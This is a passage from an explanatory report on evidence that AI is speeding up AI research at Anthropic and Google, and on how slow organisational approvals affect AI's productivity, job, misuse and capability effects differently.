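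The most detailed evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on models, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the contributions add up, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

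METR reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4. The tasks are well specified, with answers that a computer or an examiner can mark, unlike most office work. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

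Still, the finding went against what some careful forecasters expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz adds that outsiders could have missed the acceleration because released models alone suggest a single jump and otherwise steady progress, and it becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

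Coding accounts for part of this. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Kwa's colleagues disagree about the result. In the software industry, lines of code grew far faster than releases, which is a reason for caution.

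Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating parts of the work with people still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend results to more computing power and organisational investment.

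The two findings can both be right. They concern different companies, and a firm can automate much of its coding without speeding up the whole process if experiments or computing power limit its pace. METR also measured the pace of improvement and then judged how much of it AI had caused, while Google looked for acceleration across the whole process. Google's position may be changing. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a published assessment, though this one is more recent.

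AI companies have their own approval gates. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how far AI may accelerate research before the company must take extra precautions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic writes the thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them, so it has more control over its reviews than a hospital trust buying a chest-scan tool.

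In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks alone cannot show how far AI R&D has been automated. They want companies to track the extent of automation directly, along with whether it speeds up capabilities work more than safety work and whether people can still oversee research as it accelerates. These figures would also help economic forecasters, who otherwise have to infer the speed of research from its products.

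### Four effects with different delays

Approvals slow some effects of AI far more than others, and a single forecast of "AI's impact" doesn't show the difference. Suppose that over ten years better models double the average saving in Acemoglu's formula to 28.8 percent, while slow approvals halve the share of affected tasks to 2.3 percent. The productivity gain would still be 0.66 percent. But criminals and AI developers would also have the better models, and approvals would slow their use of them far less.

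| Effect | Who can hold it up | What slow approvals do |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | The employer's reviewers and sometimes a regulator | Postpone the gain, or lose it if the project dies |
| Jobs | Mostly managers | Delay replacement of staff, but not a hiring freeze |
| Misuse | The AI developer, through its safeguards | Little to attackers, but they may slow defenders |
| AI capability | The AI developer | Little directly, though lost sales may reduce funding |

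Productivity forecasts are the most exposed to approval delays, because the largest gains should come from systems connected to records and payments, where reviewers have the most power to hold up adoption. The delay still varies with the kind of work. A forecaster might reasonably allow a few months for approval of a drafting assistant and two years for a diagnostic tool, and then add the time staff need to change how they work, however quickly the tool is approved.

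AI can affect jobs before firms adopt it. A manager who expects an AI system next year can leave a vacancy unfilled today, without waiting for a committee to approve the system. Job losses can also occur at firms other than the one adopting AI. When a company builds its own program with coding agents instead of buying one, as about a third of McKinsey's respondents had done at least once, the supplier loses the sale and may need fewer staff. So far, executives expect modest job losses at their own firms. Those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues forecast that AI would cut employment by 0.7 percent over three years. In McKinsey's surveys, the share reporting a smaller workforce was less than half the share that had predicted one.

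Misuse depends least on customers' approvals, because people who commit fraud with AI don't seek them. The main checks come from AI companies, which can test models before release, refuse harmful requests and limit the most dangerous abilities to trusted users. These checks are weaker for models whose weights anyone can download. Slow approvals can increase the harm from misuse if, for example, a hospital waits nine months for a security tool while attackers use new models the week they come out. Reviewers who consider only the risk of approving a defensive tool will tend to overlook the harm from delay.

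Customers' approvals affect AI capability mainly through developers' revenue. As Todd notes, revenue pays for computing power, which helps produce the next models. If most large companies put off their purchases for a year, AI developers would have less to spend unless investors made up the difference. Investors will do so as long as they expect the customers to come, so slow adoption could continue for some time before it slowed research.
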